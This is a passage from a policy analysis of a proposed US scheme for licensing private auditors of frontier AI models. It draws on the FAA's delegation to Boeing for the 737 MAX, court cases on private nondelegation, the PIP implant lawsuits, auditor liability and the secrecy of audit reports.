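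None of this proves that delegation caused the loss of expertise. An agency with too few engineers will delegate more, so the shortage may have come first, and nobody seems to have measured the engineers' skills before and after ODA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays involved and supervises it properly. That seems right. An agency could use the time it saves to put its best engineers on the hardest problems, where they might learn more than they would from routine checks, or it could use delegation as a reason to cut engineering jobs.

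The FAA had engineers who had certified aircraft before it expanded delegation, whereas a new AI licensing office would delegate from its first day. Its staff could supervise frontier assessments for years without having carried one out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal would avoid this by starting with government examiners, whom private verifiers may join later.

### What Congress changed in 2020

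The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The agency did not want to rely only on its usual staff to evaluate the new software, so it set up an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

Boeing still had influence after the FAA took work back. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that, during the MAX's recertification, the company inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If that is correct, Boeing affected the government's evidence on pilot reaction times, the same assumption that had proved wrong before.

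In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main changes address the problems described above:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical design features before it delegates findings on them.
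- The FAA approves each new delegate and assigns an adviser to them. Companies may not stop delegates from talking to the agency, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines.
- Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to hire more engineers, inspectors and other specialists.

These changes leave the basic arrangement in place. The law also created an expert panel to review ODA. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegates in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay. Giving delegates a direct line to the regulator by law is easier than making them feel safe using it while the manufacturer still employs them.

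The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit, and the FAA accepted all of them. The auditors still considered it unclear whether the agency's oversight could detect the next high-risk problem among Boeing's delegates.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place.

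This was a fault in manufacturing rather than design. Since 2019 the FAA itself had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX, which confirms that the finished aircraft is safe to operate. It therefore certified the Alaska aircraft, which left the factory in October 2023 with the bolts missing. An inspector at the end of the production line could not see behind the cabin wall, and Boeing had no record that anyone had opened the panel, so the government's inspectors did no better than delegates would have done with the same evidence.

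The FAA responded by putting more inspectors on the factory floor to watch the work as it happened. It also capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025). American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* gives the cap as 36. The cap cost Boeing money without grounding aircraft that airlines needed, so the FAA could keep it in place for a long time.

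Boeing then regained some of its authority in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The FAA (2025) said that sharing the task would free its inspectors to observe critical stages of assembly.

After eight months of data, the FAA found that production quality was comparable no matter who issued the certificates. Boeing regained the authority to issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

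Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing is a sensible way to test a delegate, and few regulators have tried anything like it. But the result is less convincing than that of the back-checks in Gujarat, because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing them, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, so it cannot show whether Boeing's delegates would now report a dangerous design.

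### The safety record under delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record, which is one of the best of any industry. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew between 10 and 11 million flights a year and had one passenger death. The FAA has relied on delegates for more than 50 years, and most other aviation authorities use them too. If delegation were as dangerous as the MAX crashes alone suggest, there should have been many more crashes.

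But the record doesn't show that delegation made flying safer, because better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also prevented accidents. Many of the aircraft in service between 2010 and 2018 had designs that the FAA certified under the older system, when it supervised delegates individually. The record is therefore better evidence for delegation in general than for the version that Boeing used for the MAX.

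The aviation industry also learns quickly from its failures. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, crews report faults, and flight recorders usually survive a crash. Investigators identified the flaw in MCAS within weeks of the first accident, although the FAA and Boeing were too slow to act on it. An AI regulator would have far fewer incidents to learn from and could not count on a comparable recording of what went wrong.

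### What a regulator has to keep

The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator can delegate most of its technical work if it keeps its own experts, access to the raw evidence, and the ability to take work back. The FRONTIER Act only partly provides each of these.

The regulator needs its own experts to decide what is safe to delegate and to challenge assumptions such as Boeing's that pilots would respond within four seconds. The FRONTIER Act's expert panels could provide the kind of review that the FAA's advisory board gave the redesigned MCAS. But an agency usually convenes a panel about a problem it already knows about, and nobody in the FAA's Boeing oversight office knew that MCAS was a problem. Permanent staff would be more likely to notice one, if Congress funded more of them than the government's current AI testing centre has.

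A summary that left out its assumptions was almost useless to the FAA. The FRONTIER Act's provisions for direct reports and second assessments are a good start, but officials would also need the test records behind each report and a way to hear from the auditor's staff and the developer's engineers without going through managers. Congress could copy the rule in the 2020 aviation law that protects delegates' contact with the FAA.

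**The ability to take work back.** The FAA could stop Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates because it had enough inspectors to issue them itself. It could not have taken over all of Boeing's design findings, and it has never withdrawn the company's whole authorisation. Removing a single delegate once took the agency more than three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, revoking an auditor's licence or suspending a model would leave no one ready to do a new assessment if the other auditors were busy and the government had never done one.

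One solution would be for government staff themselves to do some of the back-checks on AI auditors. This would cost more, but officials would get regular practice before they needed to take over an assessment or decide whether to trust a warning.

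## Who is answerable when a private auditor is wrong?

If a licensed auditor approves a frontier model that later causes a disaster, the victims will want to sue somebody. If the auditor rejects a safe model and the developer loses months of sales, the developer will ask what right a private firm had to stop it. In the United States, constitutional law limits how much power the federal government can give the auditor, and liability law determines whether the auditor must pay damages for its mistakes.

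### What the Constitution lets a private body do

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving governmental power to a private body unless the government supervises that body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), two old cases about the coal industry define the doctrine's basic limits.

In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and the miners negotiated wages and hours for the whole industry. Smaller producers had to comply whether they agreed or not. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let private businesses regulate their competitors. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the Court accepted a revised scheme. Boards of coal producers still proposed minimum prices, but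 a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

The litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, partly concerned what counts as a private body. A 2008 law required Amtrak and a federal agency to write performance standards for passenger trains together, and allowed an arbitrator to settle any disagreement. Freight railways, which own most of the track, objected that Amtrak was a private company with regulatory power over them. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, because the government had created it, controlled its board and supervised its budget.

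The freight railways went back to the appeals court and won in 2016. The court held that a company with its own commercial interests should not regulate its competitors, even if the company counted as governmental. In 2018 the same court removed the arbitrator from the law and upheld the rest because, without the arbitrator, Amtrak could impose nothing unless the agency agreed.

An IVO would almost certainly count as private, because a licence doesn't give the government control of a firm's board or budget. The Amtrak case also suggests that an auditor with a stake in one developer should not have power over that developer's rivals, which is a constitutional reason for the conflict-of-interest rules in the FRONTIER Act.

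The Supreme Court's latest ruling is FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service affordable. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set the payments. Opponents complained that the FCC approved whatever the non-profit sent it. The Court answered that it is enough if the recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

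So a private body may advise and assess if a public agency keeps authority over it and makes the decisions. This test is fairly easy to meet. An official who approved every report without understanding it might satisfy the Constitution and still repeat the FAA's mistakes with the 737 MAX.

### The dispute over horse racing

Courts disagree about how the test applies to enforcement. The cases concern a 2020 law that set up the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that proposes rules on doping and racetrack safety for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve. The Authority can also investigate, fine and sue people in the industry.

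In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC had too little control because it couldn't rewrite the Authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" them. That settled the rulemaking question for the Fifth Circuit, but not the enforcement question.

On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside a second Fifth Circuit ruling and told that court to reconsider it in light of *Consumers' Research*, as recorded in SCOTUSblog's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority*. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, had to reconsider a similar case.

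The two courts then reached opposite conclusions. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the law, according to Courthouse News. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit concluded in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that *Consumers' Research* did not affect its earlier decision, and reissued that decision.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits differ mainly on whether it is enough for the government to review a private decision after it has taken effect. The Fifth Circuit noted that the Authority can start an investigation or impose a fine without asking the FTC. A fine applies at once unless the FTC or one of its judges pauses it, and by then the person may have settled to avoid further trouble. The Sixth Circuit thought it sufficient that an FTC judge, and possibly the FTC itself, could review a sanction afresh. The FTC could also make a rule requiring the Authority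 to get permission before it enforces anything. Part of the disagreement is procedural, since the states in the Sixth Circuit case challenged the whole law and so had to show that it could never be validly applied.

The Justice Department sides with the Sixth Circuit. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) give the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often with a riding crop. The Authority decides the case by watching a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide again. They argue that the Authority has, in practice, only made a recommendation.

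The argument works well for a video a few minutes long. But to decide an AI case again, a government office might have to repeat months of testing, with staff it doesn't have. Its legal power to overrule the auditor would then be hard to use.

Both sides have petitioned the Supreme Court, and the Congressional Research Service listed their petitions as pending in September 2026. The Justice Department wants the Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. The Court's decision could affect more than racing, because Congress modelled the racing law on the system in which private bodies regulate stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision.

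### Two ways to use an AI auditor

The FRONTIER Act uses the safer design, in which the IVO reports and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to suspend a model. If a developer refuses the IVO's demand for records, the IVO has to ask the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general to seek a penalty in court. Because the IVO can't impose fines or go to court itself, as the horseracing Authority can, even the Fifth Circuit's reasoning seems to leave most of the AI bill intact.

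The least certain part is the rules on when a developer must take corrective action, which the Under Secretary for AI Security has yet to write. If those rules required a developer to do whatever its IVO recommended, the IVO's opinion would bind the developer without any official having reviewed it. The Under Secretary could avoid this problem by confirming each recommendation before it becomes compulsory.

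In the second design, a developer may release a model only if it has a private auditor's certificate. This would save the government time, but an auditor could block a release by withholding its certificate, without any public decision. The developer could appeal, but if a competitor might overtake its model within a few months, it would probably give in to the auditor's demands first. The Fifth Circuit had a similar worry about settlements.

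Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, objected to a similar arrangement in Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024). It held that FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm from the industry before the government had reviewed the decision. A firm that has to close while it waits for that review gains little from winning later.

Private certificates are not always unconstitutional, though. A private laboratory must already test a children's product before it can be sold. But that laboratory applies a public standard to a toy, and it has far less discretion than an IVO weighing a model's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe. A release certificate would be easier to defend if officials set a precise standard and quickly reviewed refusals. It would be easiest if an official signed each certificate, and Consumers' Research suggests the signature could be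 fairly automatic.

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market would give private bodies more power than either design does, because its private regulators would write requirements and could collect fines. To adopt it at the federal level, Congress would probably have to let an agency approve or rewrite those requirements and review the fines. Waiting for each approval would use up some of the time the market was meant to save.

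The doctrine applies only to the federal government, so it would not stop California from adopting either design. State constitutions and the right to due process could still limit what California does.

### When the auditor can't be sued

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, protects a licensed IVO from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed becomes real. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct".

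This definition comes from a 2005 law protecting the makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. To meet it, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Even extreme carelessness would not meet the definition.

The bill adds further obstacles:

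- The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.
- The victim cannot demand documents from the IVO until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request.
- An IVO that followed the law and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines or recommendations has not committed willful misconduct, whatever else it did.
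- Nobody can sue for damage to property alone. If an AI system destroyed a power station without hurting anyone, the owner could not recover from an IVO that had deliberately lied about it.

The immunity applies only above the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, which for deaths and serious injuries is 50 people. Oddly, if state law allowed such suits, 40 seriously injured people could sue a careless IVO, but 60 could not. The immunity also does not cover the compliance auditors that large developers must hire, although their job is easier than an IVO's.

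An IVO would still risk its licence, and an employee who knowingly lied in a report to the government could face prosecution. Victims could also sue the developer, but a large enough disaster might bankrupt it.

### The lawsuits over PIP implants

The breast implant maker PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so many women with its implants sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected the factory without warning, tested the implants or read the business records. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice whether European law required certifiers to do any of this. In February 2017 the court ruled that they had no general duty to do so, but that a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps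 necessary to meet its obligations. National law mostly determined whether a certifier that failed to take those steps had to compensate patients. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June.

French courts took longer to decide and disagreed with one another:

- In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable.
- In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment.
- In 2017 the Toulon court, in a separate case, ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay a provisional €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, or roughly €60 million in total. TÜV Rheinland appealed.
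- In 2018 France's highest court overturned the 2015 decision and sent that case to Paris.
- In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case that about 2,700 women had brought.

These cases show that a court can hold a certifier responsible without expecting it to catch every fraud. Under the Schmitt ruling, an auditor must follow up on warning signs. If the same rule applied to AI, an auditor that noticed a week missing from a developer's monitoring records would have to find out why. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, an IVO that carelessly ignored the gap could not be sued if a catastrophe resulted.

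The French cases also show the risk of relying on lawsuits. The Paris ruling came eight years after the first judgment, and courts in different countries ruled differently for women with the same implants. An auditor can't easily learn from a court what it should have done if the ruling comes a decade after the audit.

### Would liability make auditors careful?

The case for letting victims sue is that auditors will take more care if they have to pay for their mistakes. The case for immunity is that no sensible firm will audit frontier AI if one mistake could cost it billions.

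An example shows that both arguments are partly right. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from a developer and has $50 million in assets. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it carelessly misses a fault that leads to $10 billion in damage. It could halve that chance by spending another $2 million on tests. The extra tests would prevent an average of $5 million in damage a year, so they are worth doing.

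If the IVO had to pay for all the damage, it would have a good reason to run the tests. But it can't lose more than the $50 million it owns, so an enormous lawsuit deters it little more than one that would just bankrupt it. Halving the risk therefore saves the IVO an average of only $25,000 a year, far less than the tests cost.

A law could require the IVO to buy insurance for the full $10 billion. An insurer would then have to charge at least $10 million a year, which is the IVO's whole fee. The developer could pay a higher fee, but the premium would rise quickly if the insurer was unsure of the risk, and perhaps no insurer would offer that much cover. Losing even a few auditors would matter, because the field can already assess only one or two developers thoroughly.

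So the argument for limiting an IVO's liability is good, but the argument for removing nearly all of it is much weaker. Congress could let victims sue for gross negligence up to a fixed amount and require IVOs to insure for that amount. Germany caps the damages that financial auditors owe for ordinary negligence, and the EU generally requires the notified bodies that certify medical devices to carry liability insurance. Liability capped at $50 million would not cover the damage from a catastrophe, nor would it by itself make the extra tests profitable in the example above. But it would give insurers a reason to question auditors that skimp on their work, and it would give victims a way to obtain evidence.

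Victims would still need another source of money. The 2005 medicines law paired its immunity with a compensation fund, but the FRONTIER Act's immunity clause has none. A levy on developers could pay for one.

### Reports that the public can't read

Even if nobody can sue an auditor, it can still be accountable if people can read its reasons. But the FRONTIER Act lets a developer redact the public copy of its IVO's report. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may also remove details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", the safeguards that the IVO was assessing, so the public might learn that the IVO was satisfied without learning why.

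Some of this secrecy is necessary. If an IVO finds a way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing the method before the developer fixes it would be reckless. The bill allows only redactions that are reasonably necessary, and the developer must describe and justify them. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have joined the scheme, can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide. Journalists and victims have no right to bring a challenge.

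They also could not get the report through freedom-of-information law. The bill exempts IVO reports, summaries and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary. Existing law already protects trade secrets and classified information, but it usually requires an agency to release whatever it can separate from them. The new exemption has no such requirement and no expiry date, so it could keep a report secret long after the developer had fixed the faults or withdrawn the model.

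Defenders of the bill can reply that the people who need the details will get them. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. This improves on the summary that the FAA received for the 737 MAX. A competent official can do more with the full report than the public could.

But this reply assumes that officials will act on what they read. If an IVO warned of a serious weakness and the Under Secretary ignored it, the redactions could hide the warning from voters, who already can't read the assessments of the government's own testing centre. State attorneys general are a partial check, because those who join the scheme would receive IVO reports and could sue developers for penalties without the Under Secretary's permission. They also answer to different voters from federal officials.

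Secrecy and immunity also reinforce each other. Someone injured in a catastrophe would have to describe the IVO's deliberate misconduct convincingly enough to avoid dismissal before seeing any of its documents, and much of the evidence might be in the redacted passages. Congress could keep dangerous details secret and still require the public version to include the IVO's overall conclusion, what it could not examine, and whether it thought the developer's response was adequate. Congress could also set a date for reviewing each redaction, so the public could eventually learn whether an auditor had missed a fault or an official had ignored one.
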